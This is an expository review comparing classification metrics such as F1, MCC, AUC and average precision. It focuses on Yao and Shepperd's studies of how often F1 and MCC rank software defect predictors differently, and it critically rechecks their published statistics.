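The definition of F1 gives TP = F1 × (P + k)/2. Substituting this into the equal-count formula for MCC above and dividing the numerator and denominator by n² gives the result. On one data set ρ is constant, so if two classifiers also have the same σ, MCC increases linearly with F1, and the two metrics can disagree only when σ differs.

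Since σ can vary only within certain limits, each value of F1 allows a range of MCC values. With 5% positives, an F1 of 0.4 allows an MCC between 0.37 and 0.49. With 50% positives, it allows anything from −0.58 to 0.38. Lavazza and Morasca use these ranges to work out how large a lead in F1 guarantees a lead in MCC. If the weaker classifier has an F1 of F, the stronger one needs more than

[ρ + √((2ρ²(1 − F) + (1 − ρ)F) / (2 − (1 + ρ)F))] / (1 + ρ)

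If one classifier has F = 0.6, the other needs an F above 0.663 to guarantee a higher MCC when 5% of cases are positive, and above 0.783 when 50% are. A smaller lead may or may not carry over to MCC, depending on how many cases each classifier flags.

They conclude that F1 and MCC tend to rank classifiers alike when positives are rare, and that this supports the use of F1 in information retrieval. But the two metrics can still disagree as prevalence approaches zero, because MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall, √(precision × recall), while F1 is their harmonic mean. In that limit, a classifier needs an F1 of 0.655 to guarantee a higher MCC than one with an F1 of 0.6, barely less than it needs at 5% prevalence.

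An example from their appendix shows this. One classifier has a recall of 0.2 and a precision of 0.8, and another has a recall of 0.3 and a precision of 0.5. The second has the higher F1 (0.375 against 0.32), but the first has the higher geometric mean of precision and recall (0.400 against 0.387). With 1% positives, the first also has the higher MCC (0.397 against 0.383), so F1 and MCC disagree about this pair even though positives are very rare.

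For classifiers that do better than chance, higher precision and higher recall each raise both F1 and MCC. The two metrics can therefore disagree only if one classifier has higher recall and the other has higher precision. This condition is stricter than one classifier having both more true positives and more false alarms. For example, a classifier with 60 true positives and 30 false alarms has more of both than one with 30 and 20, but it also has higher precision and higher recall, so it scores higher on both F1 and MCC.

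These results show what is possible on a data set, but not how often real pairs fall in the range where the metrics can disagree. Yao and Shepperd found little relationship between class imbalance and the differences between F1 and MCC in published results.

Lavazza and Morasca also calculated MCC for studies that had reported only F1, precision and recall. One of these studies tested four methods on six software projects, with prevalence between 0.25 and 0.63, and concluded that a method called CoForest was best on all but one. By the calculated MCC, naive Bayes was best on all six. But some of these MCC values can't be right. On the project SWT, CoForest's F1 of 0.57 and the prevalence of 0.247 imply an MCC of at least 0.40 by Lavazza and Morasca's own formula, but their table gives 0.23. The table's value for the project JDT.Core is also too low. The F1, precision, recall and prevalence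 used for these two projects cannot all come from the same confusion matrix, so the reversal on JDT.Core is in doubt. The other four reversals do not have this problem.

### Why AUC is a different kind of metric

The results on dominance and equal counts do not extend to AUC. Accuracy, F1 and MCC each score a single point in ROC space, while AUC scores the whole curve that a model traces as its threshold changes. Yao and Shepperd describe AUC as a property of a family of classifiers, of which people can use only one at a time.

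Suppose two models, C and D, each rank five positive and five negative cases and flag the top five. From top to bottom, C ranks four positives, five negatives and the last positive. D ranks three positives, two negatives, two positives and three negatives. C has four true positives and one false alarm, while D has three and two, so C dominates D and scores higher on accuracy, F1 and MCC. But C ranks the positive case higher in 20 of the 25 positive–negative pairs and D does so in 21, so their AUCs are 0.80 and 0.84. C's last positive ranks below all five negatives, so it counts as five misordered pairs in AUC but only one miss in the other metrics.

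If one model's ROC curve is above another's everywhere, its AUC is higher, and with a suitable threshold it can match or beat the other on any of the threshold metrics. But it can still score worse at the threshold the researchers used.

Lavazza, Morasca and Rotoloni (2023), in *On the reliability of the area under the ROC curve*, compared AUC with MCC by treating each MCC contour as a ROC curve and calculating the area under it. The two metrics agreed well on balanced data, but AUC became very high when one class was much larger than the other. For an MCC of 0.5, for example, the area is about 0.86 when half the cases are positive and about 0.94 when a tenth are. An AUC of 0.94 may therefore correspond to quite different MCC values on different data sets. This matters less when two classifiers are compared on one data set, where conflicts between the metrics come from the shapes of the two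 ROC curves and the position of the thresholds.

### Listing every possible confusion matrix

Another way to find where two metrics could disagree is to list every confusion matrix possible for a test set of a given size. For n cases, there are (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 such matrices, or 12,341 when n is 40. Yao and Shepperd (2021) calculated F1 and Youden's index for all but 940 of these, which left at least one of the two undefined. Many matrices had a high F1 even though they were worse than guessing. With 35 true positives, 1 false positive, 4 false negatives and no true negatives, F1 is 0.93 and Youden's index is −0.10.

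That exercise compares two scores for one matrix, whereas *BenchMetrics*, by Canbek, Taskaya Temizel and Sagiroglu, compares pairs of matrices. With 25 cases, there are 3,276 possible matrices and about 5.4 million pairs. F1 and MCC ranked the two matrices in opposite orders in 21% of the pairs, and the paper counted the other 79% as consistent. Yao and Shepperd found a similar share of reversals, 22%, in published results, but the similarity seems to be a coincidence.

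Most of the pairs in the list could never occur in a real comparison, because the two matrices have different numbers of positives. A data set with 8 positives and 32 negatives allows only 9 × 33 = 297 of the 12,341 matrices for 40 cases. Gösgens and colleagues kept the true labels the same within each pair to avoid this problem, and checked every possibility for up to ten cases. F1 and MCC first differ when there are three cases, and the only conflict at that size is the tie on F1 when TP = 0.

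The list also gives every matrix the same weight. Reversing all of a classifier's predictions changes the sign of its MCC, so each matrix with a positive MCC has a counterpart with a negative one. As a result, almost half of the matrices in the list are worse than chance. In the published results that Yao and Shepperd collected, only 2.3% of MCC values were negative.

Even with the number of positives fixed, the reversal rate depends on how many pairs involve a trade-off. If we pick two points at random in ROC space, one dominates the other about half the time, so the reversal rate for accuracy and balanced accuracy can't be much above 50%. With a single model at several thresholds, almost every pair is a trade-off, because a stricter threshold can only remove true positives and false alarms. Gösgens and colleagues studied rain forecasts of this kind, which is how accuracy and balanced accuracy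 could disagree in 96.5% of comparisons.

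## The F1 and MCC studies in software defect prediction

How often F1 and MCC rank two classifiers differently in practice depends on which classifiers researchers compare, so it has to be estimated from published results. Yao and Shepperd collected such results for software defect prediction, first from eight papers (2020) and then from 38 (2021). The metrics ranked the two classifiers in opposite order in 23% of the comparisons in the first study and 22% in the second.

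### Predicting which code has bugs

Few projects have time to test all their code equally thoroughly. Researchers in software defect prediction train classifiers on records of past bugs to predict which files, classes or methods are likely to contain bugs. A team could then concentrate its testing on those parts. Some researchers also train a classifier on one project and use it to predict bugs in another.

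Destefanis and colleagues estimate that the Scopus database alone contains about 1,585 defect prediction experiments from 2019 to 2023. Almost all of the papers they audited reused existing data, most often from a public archive called Promise.

F1 was already common in defect prediction research when Yao and Shepperd began their studies. For the second study, they searched Google Scholar in May 2020 for defect prediction experiments from the previous five years and got 2,250 results, of which 978 mentioned F1 or one of its other names. They read a random sample of 291 of the 978 and found that 82% used the metric in their analysis. That implies that about 800 papers used F1, or more than a third of all the results. If F1 often favours a different classifier from MCC, the choice of metric could affect many of these papers.

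### Why Yao and Shepperd distrust F1

Yao and Shepperd's best-known objection to F1 is that it ignores true negatives. They also find F1 scores hard to interpret, because the score achieved by guessing depends on prevalence, the share of files that are defective. Lavazza and Morasca show that if a classifier flags that same share of files at random, its precision and recall both equal the prevalence on average, and they use prevalence as the baseline for F1 too. An F1 of 0.25 is therefore well above guessing if 5% of the files are defective and well below it if half are, whereas an MCC of 0.25 is better than guessing on any data set.

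This can affect which of two classifiers looks better. In an example from Yao and Shepperd's first paper, 10 of 20 components are defective. One classifier does no better than guessing, with 5 true positives and 5 false positives, so its F1 is 0.50 and its MCC is 0. Another has 6 true positives and 7 false positives, so its F1 is 12/23, or 0.52, and its MCC is −0.10. The second classifier has the higher F1, although it does worse than guessing. At an F1 of 0.5, one extra true positive can offset up to three extra false positives, and the second classifier has only two more than the first.

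Another criticism of F1 is that it merges precision and recall, so two very different classifiers can have the same score. A team that must not miss bugs wants high recall, while a team with little time for testing wants high precision. Any single score has this limitation, including MCC, which can give a cautious classifier and a lenient one the same value.

Lavazza and Morasca share many of these concerns and recommend MCC, but they point out that the usual examples of F1 ignoring true negatives compare results from different data sets. On a single data set, the false positives determine the true negatives, so F1 reflects a classifier's overall performance. The objection about true negatives therefore applies more strongly to comparing F1 scores across projects than to choosing between two classifiers on the same project.

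Both of Yao and Shepperd's papers call MCC unbiased. Destefanis and colleagues, including Shepperd, later described it as "not completely unbiased" and warned that it can degrade when one class is extremely rare. They still recommend it over F1.

### Finding papers that report both metrics

Few defect prediction papers print their confusion matrices, so Yao and Shepperd needed papers that had already reported both F1 and MCC. In November 2019 they searched Google Scholar for pages containing "software defect", "classifier", "data", "F1" and "MCC", and got 53 results. To be included, a paper had to:

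- date from 2014 or later
- have passed peer review
- be available in full and in English
- deal with software defect prediction
- report F1 and MCC for the same comparisons
- test its classifiers on unseen data through cross-validation
- present new results

Eight papers qualified. The search missed many others because researchers often call F1 the F-measure. After a reviewer suggested adding such synonyms, Yao and Shepperd found eight more papers but did not have time to analyse them before publication. Those papers contain about 4,200 comparisons, more than the whole original sample.

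The second search, in January 2021, was much broader. Yao and Shepperd again used Google Scholar, but also followed citations in both directions and drew on their earlier results. They found 194 candidates, which they each checked independently. The most common reason for exclusion was not reporting both F1 and MCC, which ruled out 69 papers. Another 45 dealt with a different problem, and 24 had not passed peer review. They kept 38 papers. (The exclusions in their table add up to 158, which would leave 36, but the appendix lists 38.) Thirty-two of the 38 date from 2018 or later, since few researchers in the field reported MCC before then.

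Splitting each paper's results into pairwise comparisons puts papers with very different aims and statistical methods into one format. It also matches a software team's decision about whether to prefer one classifier to another.

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 8 | 38 |
| Data sets | 112 | 97 |
| Comparisons | 4,017 | 12,471 |
| Comparisons per paper | 14 to 1,512 (median 282) | 6 to 1,890 (median 140.5) |
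| Median difference in F1 | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| Discordant comparisons | 927 (23.1%) | 2,737 (21.9%) |

The larger study has fewer data sets, probably because Yao and Shepperd counted them differently. In 2020 they treated each release of a project, each subsample of a larger file and each heavily processed version as a separate data set. In 2021 they reported 97 distinct data sets and noted that papers often use different names for the same data or don't state which version they used.

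About half of the comparisons in the larger sample (6,401) come from just four papers, according to the appendix of the 2021 paper. One of the four, a benchmark of methods for predicting bugs across projects, contributes 1,890, while the paper with the fewest contributes six. (The appendix's counts add up to 12,571, 100 more than the total used in the analysis.) Yao and Shepperd observed that papers with many comparisons tended to be large benchmarks, while those with few tended to promote a new method and test it against a small number of older ones.

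### How many comparisons reversed

The exact rate in the 2021 study is 21.95%, with a very narrow confidence interval that treats all 12,471 comparisons as independent. The close match with the 23% from 2020 is less impressive than it looks, because seven of the eight papers in the first study are also in the second. Those seven account for 3,887 of the second study's comparisons, nearly a third of the total.

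We can use the overlap to estimate the rate in the new papers alone. If the seven papers gave the same results in both studies, they contained between 797 and 927 of the reversals, depending on how many came from the eighth paper. That leaves between 1,810 and 1,940 reversals in roughly 8,600 new comparisons, or about 21% to 23%. So the first result held up on papers that Yao and Shepperd had not used before.

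The correlation between the two metrics was less stable. Across all the scores in the first sample, Spearman's rank correlation between F1 and MCC was 0.82, while in the second it was only 0.62. The reversal rate went down slightly, even though a weaker correlation would suggest more reversals. The correlation mixes scores from different data sets, so it partly reflects differences in prevalence between projects, whereas a concordance rate compares classifiers only within a data set. The two correlations alone would therefore mislead a reader about how often the metrics rank classifiers differently.

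The rate also varied between papers. Yao and Shepperd plotted it for each of the 38 papers and found that the median differed from the pooled 21.95%, partly because a few papers had both many comparisons and many reversals.

All of these results come from papers that reported MCC alongside F1, but Yao and Shepperd are mainly concerned with papers that reported only F1. They suggest that the problem could be worse in those papers, since their sample consists of recent, peer-reviewed work that is probably better than average. This doesn't follow directly, because a careful paper that compares many evenly matched classifiers may have more reversals than a careless one that compares a strong method with a very weak one. Yao and Shepperd also stress that they are not criticising the researchers who wrote the 38 papers, whose fuller reporting made the analysis possible.

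In 2020 they concluded that almost a quarter of published results based on F1 are likely to be incorrect. This conclusion assumes that MCC is right whenever the two metrics disagree.

### Small differences reverse more often

Both studies examined whether reversals are concentrated among classifiers with similar F1 scores. Yao and Shepperd ranked the comparisons by the absolute difference in F1, divided them into thirds, and compared the lowest third with the highest. They left out the middle third to avoid comparing adjacent groups. The table gives the reversal rate in each third.

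| Absolute difference in F1 | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 455 of 1,339 (34%) | 1,364 of 4,080 (33%) |
| Middle third | 286 of 1,339 (21%) | 943 of 4,438 (21%) |
| Highest third | 186 of 1,339 (14%) | 430 of 3,953 (11%) |

The 2020 paper omits the middle row, but subtracting the other two thirds from the totals gives it. The 2021 groups differ slightly in size, probably because many comparisons at the boundaries have the same rounded difference.

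The pattern is clear and almost the same in both studies, as one would expect if a small lead is easier to overturn. But the description of it in the 2021 paper contains a mistake. The lowest third in that study consists of comparisons with an F1 difference below 0.031, and Yao and Shepperd write that such a result is "as likely as not" to point in the wrong direction, with a probability of about 0.5. The figure comes from a column of odds. There were 1,364 reversals and 2,716 agreements, so the odds of a reversal are 1,364/2,716, or 0.502. The probability is the number of reversals divided by all the comparisons in the group:

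1,364 / (1,364 + 2,716) = 0.334

The mistake is in the June 2021 version, which thanks the journal's reviewers for their comments. The mistake makes small differences in F1 look much less informative than they are. If half of these differences reversed under MCC, a small lead in F1 would predict which classifier has the higher MCC no better than a coin toss. With a reversal rate of one in three, the classifier with the higher F1 also has the higher MCC about two-thirds of the time.

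The paper's advice to readers also confuses odds with probability. Yao and Shepperd recommend giving little credence to an F1 difference unless it is around 0.1 or more, and warn that even then there is about a 12% chance that the direction is wrong. The 12% figure is the odds for the highest third, 0.122. The probability is 10.9%, so the error hardly matters here, since odds and probabilities are close when both are small.

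The 2020 paper has a different problem. Yao and Shepperd report that the odds of a reversal were 4.36 times as high in the lowest third as in the highest. Their own table gives

(455/884) / (186/1,153) = 3.19

Both the preprint and the authors' copy of the conference paper have 4.36. It doesn't look like a typo, since the confidence interval printed with it, 3.53 to 5.39, contains 4.36 and excludes 3.19. The ratio may come from an earlier or later set of counts. The corresponding ratio in the 2021 paper, 4.11, does match its table.

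In the 2020 data, a comparison in the lowest third was 2.4 times as likely to reverse as one in the highest third, and in the 2021 data it was 3.1 times as likely. The odds ratios are larger because an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of probabilities when the event is fairly common, as reversals of small differences were here.

### The unexpected result on class imbalance

Defective components are usually a small minority, and Yao and Shepperd expected F1 and MCC to conflict most on the data sets where such components were rarest. Across the 112 data sets in the first study, the share of defective components ranged from 0.4% to 95.6%, with a median of about 13.5%.

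They found little association between this share and the proportion of comparisons that reversed. Spearman's correlation was 0.24, in the opposite direction to the one they had expected. Reversals were somewhat more common on data sets where closer to half of the components were defective. If the data sets were independent, a correlation this far from zero would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. But many are releases or subsamples of the same projects, so the evidence is weaker than that.

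A later result by Lavazza and Morasca makes the direction of the correlation less surprising. They found that a lead in F1 has to be larger on balanced data to guarantee a lead in MCC, so reversals should be more common on balanced data, other things being equal. But papers also differ a great deal in other ways, especially in how many components each classifier flags, which could explain why the correlation is so weak.

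Yao and Shepperd's expectation seems to have come from a different property of F1. On very imbalanced data, a classifier can have a high F1 and still be worse than guessing. F1 is then a misleading measure of how good the classifier is, but it may be misleading to a similar extent for both classifiers in a pair, which would leave their order unchanged.

The measure of imbalance may also be inaccurate. Researchers had rebalanced 35 of the 112 data sets, for example by duplicating defective cases or removing clean ones, and Yao and Shepperd used the share of defective components after rebalancing. F1 and MCC depend on that share in the test data. If researchers rebalanced only the training data, as they normally should, the recorded share was wrong for those data sets, and the true correlation could be stronger or weaker than 0.24. Yao and Shepperd acknowledge that they did not know the imbalance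 precisely, but doubt that better figures would change the result.

### The Log4j outliers

When Yao and Shepperd plotted F1 against MCC for the first sample, two clusters of points lay far from the rest. Both clusters were the Log4j scores described earlier, with an F1 close to 1 and an MCC around zero or below. They came from a 2019 paper on a neural network for defect prediction.

When more than 95% of the components are defective, a classifier can get such scores by flagging almost everything. Suppose 190 of 200 components are defective, and a classifier flags 186 of these and all 10 clean components. It identifies none of the clean components correctly, but its F1 is still 372/386, or 0.96, while its MCC is −0.03.

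Yao and Shepperd suggest that the paper treated clean components as positive, but that would not explain these scores. Clean components made up less than 5% of the data, and when positives are that rare, a classifier with a nearly perfect F1 must also have a nearly perfect MCC. By Lavazza and Morasca's formula, an F1 of 0.95 at 5% prevalence implies an MCC of about 0.95. More likely, the paper treated defective components as positive, as usual, and its classifiers flagged almost every component as defective.

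The Log4j results show that a high F1 can mean little when nearly every case is positive, but they contribute little to the 23%. The whole 2019 paper supplies 336 comparisons to the second study's sample, and Log4j is only one of that paper's data sets. An outlier on the plot is also not necessarily a reversal, because one classifier can be slightly ahead of another on both metrics even when both have an F1 near 0.96 and an MCC near zero.

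### The case for counting signs

An obvious objection to the method is that it counts a reversal even when the two classifiers are almost tied. Yao and Shepperd concede that the sign doesn't show the size of a difference. In the first paper, they defend the method as a general measure that doesn't depend on any particular experiment or statistical test. In the second, they add that a change of sign inverts the meaning of a result, since it leads a reader to choose the other classifier, and that any minimum difference required for a reversal would be arbitrary.

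Their other argument is about how researchers reach their conclusions. In 10 of the 38 papers, researchers preferred the classifier with the higher score, however small the lead, so their conclusions depended only on the sign of the difference. Another 24 papers used significance tests, and the remaining four used other methods, were unclear or had a different purpose. Yao and Shepperd argue that even tiny differences will usually be statistically significant in this field because the data sets are large. They support this with a simulation based on typical NASA data, with 911 components and a standard deviation of 0.035, in which a test could detect an F1 difference of less than 0.01.

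The simulation doesn't seem to support the argument. Its confidence interval is as wide as one calculated from 911 separate F1 scores for each classifier. But each F1 score is calculated over a whole test set, so ten-fold cross-validation on a data set with 911 components provides only ten scores. With ten scores per classifier and the same standard deviation, a difference would have to be about 0.03 to be significant in an ordinary test. That is roughly the upper limit of the lowest third, so many of the comparisons in that group would not have passed such a test on a single data set. Researchers who repeat the cross-validation many times, or test across many data sets, can detect smaller differences.

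Yao and Shepperd also found that only 426 of the 2,737 reversals (15.6%, although the paper prints 15%) had an F1 difference below 0.01. Even if all 426 counted as agreements, 18.5% of the comparisons would still be reversals. Half of all reversals fall in the third of comparisons with the smallest F1 differences, those below 0.031, so a higher cut-off removes many more. Without that third, 1,373 of the remaining 8,391 comparisons reverse, or 16%. Near-ties on F1 explain some of the 22%, but not most of it.

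This check uses only the difference in F1. If a classifier led by 0.10 on F1 and trailed by 0.001 on MCC, the comparison would count as a large reversal although the two classifiers barely differ on MCC. The published tables don't show how common such cases are. Yao and Shepperd posted their raw data and code in March 2021, under the title *The impact of using biased classification performance metrics on software defect prediction research* (2021), so other researchers could repeat the check with a minimum difference on both metrics.

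## Agreement rates for other metrics and fields

The 22% reversal rate applies only to F1 and MCC in defect prediction. For other metrics and other kinds of classifier, researchers have found agreement rates from 3.5% to 100%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they compared and how they counted, so few of the rates are directly comparable.

### An early comparison of 18 metrics

By the mid-2000s, researchers knew that accuracy and AUC could lead to different conclusions about the same algorithms. *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification* (Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu, 2009) cites a 2003 paper that found naive Bayes and pruned decision trees very similar in accuracy, and a 2005 paper that compared the same algorithms and found naive Bayes significantly better in AUC.

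To see how common such conflicts were, they ran six algorithms on 30 data sets and scored the results with 18 metrics. They repeated five-fold cross-validation 20 times, which gave 600 results per data set. For each data set, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each pair of metrics, then averaged the correlations over the data sets.

Accuracy had a correlation of 0.95 with F1 (averaged over the classes), 0.92 with balanced accuracy and 0.70 with AUC. Its correlation with log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was only 0.40. MCC was not among the 18 metrics.

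We can roughly convert a Spearman correlation into an agreement rate. If the scores on two metrics followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.95 would mean agreement on about 90% of pairs, and 0.70 would mean about 75%.

Even these rough figures may be too high for comparisons between classifiers. The correlations seem to cover all 600 results on a data set, which form 179,700 pairs. Only 1,500 of these pairs, less than 1%, consist of two algorithms tested on the same fold. The rest compare results from different folds, and an easy fold tends to raise the scores on every metric.

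Correlations were much lower on imbalanced data. When the classes were about the same size, accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 were almost interchangeable. The paper is unclear about the effect of having more than two classes. Its results section describes the correlations as slightly stronger in that case, but its conclusion describes them as worse.

Ferri and colleagues also tested how often metrics correctly ranked two artificial classifiers, one about 95% accurate and the other about 90%, as they added noise. When they corrupted the true labels, accuracy and similar metrics ranked the worse classifier higher 29% of the time on average, compared with about 31% for AUC. When they instead disturbed the predicted probabilities, AUC ranked the classifiers wrongly about 9% of the time and accuracy about 18%. Two metrics can therefore disagree because one is less affected by a particular kind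 of noise.

### Accuracy, F1 and MCC outside defect prediction

Gösgens and colleagues measured how often several pairs of metrics disagreed on the same rain forecasts. The six thresholds form 15 pairs, and comparing each pair on 12 days and for 12 forecast periods, from ten minutes to two hours ahead, gives 2,160 comparisons. The table shows agreement rates, converted from their disagreement rates.

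| | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | | 44.4% | 48.0% |
| F1 | | | 96.6% |

F1 and MCC disagreed in only 3.4% of comparisons, although almost every pair of thresholds involves a trade-off. This is probably because both metrics peak at similar thresholds. Both scores fall as the threshold moves away from its peak value in either direction, so the metrics rank most pairs alike. Accuracy and balanced accuracy, by contrast, tend to peak at opposite ends of the range.

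The rates also depended on how far ahead the forecast was. MCC and a symmetric version of balanced accuracy agreed perfectly on ten-minute forecasts but noticeably less on two-hour ones.

The same paper ranks seven programs that sort sentences into five grades of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. We used its table of ranks to count how often two metrics agree on which program in a pair is better. Of the 21 pairs, accuracy and MCC agree on 20 (95%), F1 and MCC on 17 (81%), and accuracy and F1 on 16 (76%). F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for each class.

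Accuracy and MCC agreed much more often on sentiment than on rain, while F1 and MCC agreed less often. MCC agreed more often with F1 than with accuracy on rain, but the reverse was true on sentiment. An agreement rate describes two metrics on a particular set of classifiers and data, so it may be very different on others.

Gösgens and colleagues compared ten leading models on ImageNet, a large image collection with classes of equal size. The metrics first disagreed over the fifth and sixth places, between two models whose accuracies were 86.46% and 86.43%. Standard MCC ranked the more accurate model higher, while a version averaged over classes ranked the other higher. F1 and the Jaccard coefficient, which always agree on two-class problems, also disagreed because the researchers averaged both over the classes. Disagreements over gaps this small have little practical importance.

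Another small sample comes from crime prediction. Li (2024), in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation*, trained five models to predict reoffending from the records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and included a sixth model that guessed at random. In the resulting table of ranks, F1 and MCC agree on 13 of the 15 pairs (87%). But every overall metric ranked the random guesser last, so the five pairs that include it were almost guaranteed to agree. Among the five trained models, F1 and MCC agree on eight of ten pairs (80%), which is close to the rate in defect prediction.

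### AUC and average precision

Average precision, the area under the precision–recall curve, is a common alternative to AUC when positives are rare. Both metrics depend on how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Zhou and colleagues show that when a new risk model replaces an old one, the change in either metric is a weighted average of the change in how well the model separates the two groups at different levels of risk. AUC weights every level equally, while average precision gives more weight to the cases with the highest scores, and this emphasis grows as positives become rarer.

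Their medical example compares two models that predict ovarian failure in women who survived childhood cancer. The old model used the radiation dose prescribed for the abdomen and pelvis, and the new one used an estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries. In a test on 875 survivors, 50 of whom had ovarian failure, the new model had a slightly lower AUC (0.94 against 0.96) but a much higher average precision (0.68 against 0.46). Of the 37 women the new model put in the highest risk group, 30 had ovarian failure, compared with six of the 13 the old model put there. The new model was better at the top of the ranking and slightly worse lower down, and AUC gives the losses lower down the same weight as the gains at the top.

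To measure how often such conflicts occur, Zhou and colleagues invented a population in which two markers and their interaction determine disease risk. The old model uses one marker and the new model uses both, but neither includes the interaction. They varied the strengths of the markers and the interaction to create 640 scenarios at each of five prevalences. They calculated the true value of each metric from the assumed distributions, so none of the disagreements come from sampling error.

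The table converts their concordance scores to agreement rates. The Brier score is scaled so that higher is better.

| Prevalence | Average precision and Brier | AUC and Brier | AUC and average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.6% | 83.0% | 79.5% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| 10% | 94.8% | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| 20% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 100% | 96.1% |

AUC and average precision agree least at every prevalence, tying with average precision and Brier at 50%. (The figures for 50% conflict with the paper's text, which gives only positive changes in all three metrics at that prevalence. That would mean 100% agreement.)

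Two unrelated metrics would agree about 87% of the time here because the new model is usually ahead, so an agreement rate of 80% or more is not necessarily high. AUC and average precision agreed in 86.9% of all 3,200 scenarios. The old model had the higher AUC in 29 scenarios and the higher average precision in 389. The rates in the table imply 418 disagreements, which is the sum of those two counts, so the old model was never ahead on both metrics. The results therefore give no sign that the two metrics can jointly identify a new model that makes predictions worse.

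The agreement between average precision and the Brier score is more informative. At 1% prevalence, the old model had the better average precision in at least 102 of the 640 scenarios, and it also had the better Brier score in at least 80 of those.

The exact percentages depend on the scenarios. Zhou and colleagues gave every combination of marker strengths the same weight, but real markers may not be spread so evenly. When they removed the interaction, the new model was correct, and it did better on all three metrics every time.

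Bi and colleagues studied 13 metrics, including AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve, on 301 real networks. They used 26 algorithms for predicting missing links, which gives 325 pairs of algorithms per network. Seven of the metrics always agree in this task, so precision was used to represent all seven. This left seven metrics to compare, which form 21 pairs.

For each pair of metrics, they calculated Kendall's tau on each network and averaged the results. Two variants of AUC that emphasise the top of the ranking had a correlation of almost 1 with each other. Five pairs had correlations above 0.8, which corresponds to agreement on more than 90% of comparisons. The other 15, including the pairing of AUC with the area under the precision–recall curve, had correlations between 0.5 and 0.8, or 75% to 90% agreement. These percentages count a tie as half an agreement.

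This range overlaps with the results of Zhou and colleagues, but it is better evidence of real agreement. The 26 algorithms are not divided into an old model and an improved one, so there is no obvious reason for the metrics to favour one side of each comparison.

Bi and colleagues also tested whether noise alone could explain the disagreements. In a simulation, they took two metrics with the same true ranking of algorithms and added random noise to the scores on each network. The average correlation between the metrics was only about 0.49. When they averaged each algorithm's rank over many networks before computing the correlation, the noise cancelled out and the correlation approached 1. On the real data, averaging the ranks first gave similar correlations to averaging the correlations across networks, so the metrics disagree systematically about which algorithms are better.

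They also replaced the full set of unlinked pairs with a random sample as large as the set of true links. Twenty of the 21 correlations were still well below 1, so class imbalance alone does not explain the disagreement either.

### A disagreement caused by the scoring procedure

In the gene perturbation study, agreement between overlap and precision fell from about 92% to 52% as the number of genes, N, rose from 50 to 4,000. This is surprising because the two metrics have nearly the same formula. Each compares a list of the genes that changed most in the experiment with a list of the genes a model predicts will change most. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* attributes much of the disagreement to how the evaluation software creates the list of predicted genes.

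The experiment measures gene activity in many cells, but most of the models predict only one average profile. The software copies that profile to match the number of real cells, then tests whether each gene differs significantly from its level in untreated cells. The test treats the copies as independent observations, although they add no information. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6.

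As a result, the software classes far too many predicted changes as significant. Across all the models, 67% of predictions passed the test. The figure was 69% even for a baseline that predicts the average of the untreated cells, and so contains no information about the altered gene.

Overlap stops counting at the end of the list of genes that changed significantly in the experiment. Precision stops at the end of the list of genes that the model predicts will change, but it rarely reaches the end because these lists are so long. If both lists contain at least N genes, the two scores are identical. The experimental list was long enough in 70% of cases at N = 50 but in only 21% at N = 1,000, so the scores diverge more as N grows.

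The study compared eight methods on six data sets with five test splits each. Between the smallest and largest N, the best method by precision changed in 87% of the 30 combinations of data set and split. The best method by overlap, mean squared error or Pearson correlation changed in at most a third. Mean squared error and Pearson correlation also remained fairly consistent with each other, as their tau fell only from 0.77 to 0.66, or from about 89% to 83% agreement.

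A low agreement rate may therefore come from a flaw in how one metric was calculated rather than a real difference in what the metrics reward. Someone who saw only the 52% might conclude that overlap and precision measure unrelated abilities.

### Changing the population and keeping the metric

The order of two classifiers can also change under a single metric if the population changes. Li tested this by replacing cases in the Broward County data, 30 at a time, to move the prevalence of reoffending from 45% down to 8% and up to 83%. This produced 156 data sets of the same size. Li ranked the six models on each and calculated how much each model's rank varied.

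| Metric | Variance in rank, five trained models |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.11 to 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| MCC | 0.59 to 1.25 |
| F1 | 1.26 to 2.21 |

AUC gave the most stable rankings, which Li attributes to its use of every threshold. The other metrics used a fixed threshold of 0.5. At the lowest prevalence, the models flagged almost nobody at that threshold, so their F1 scores depended on a few cases.

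Li concludes that metrics less affected by prevalence rank models more consistently, and describes MCC as second to AUC for most of the models. But in Li's table, accuracy is second for three of the five trained models and MCC for only one. This fits poorly with the general conclusion because accuracy changes a great deal with prevalence.

The method of altering prevalence may also have affected the rankings. The data set with the fewest reoffenders contains 5,719 records of people who did not reoffend, but the original had only 3,439, so many are copies. A random split can put copies of the same record in both the training and test data, which would help models that memorise individual cases.

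Stability is also different from agreement. Two metrics could each rank the models in the same order on all 156 data sets and still disagree with each other on every pair of models. A metric that always ranked models alphabetically would be perfectly stable but useless for comparing their performance.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) instead varied the mix of tasks in a test set. It analysed 35 uncertainty scores for one language model, Stable LM 2 12B. Each score estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, and AUC measures how well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones. The model's 11,019 answers were to four sets of questions, on general knowledge, conversation, school mathematics and trivia.

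Thirty-five scores form 595 pairs. In the half of the data analysed first, 419 pairs (70%) changed order depending on the mix of tasks, and the other 176 kept the same order in every possible mix. When each task had to make up at least 5% of the data, 350 pairs (59%) still changed order.

A reversal is easy to understand if one score is better on mathematics and the other on trivia. But in 62 cases, one score was better on all four tasks but worse on some mixture of them. This is possible because AUC on the combined data also compares wrong answers from one task with right answers from another.

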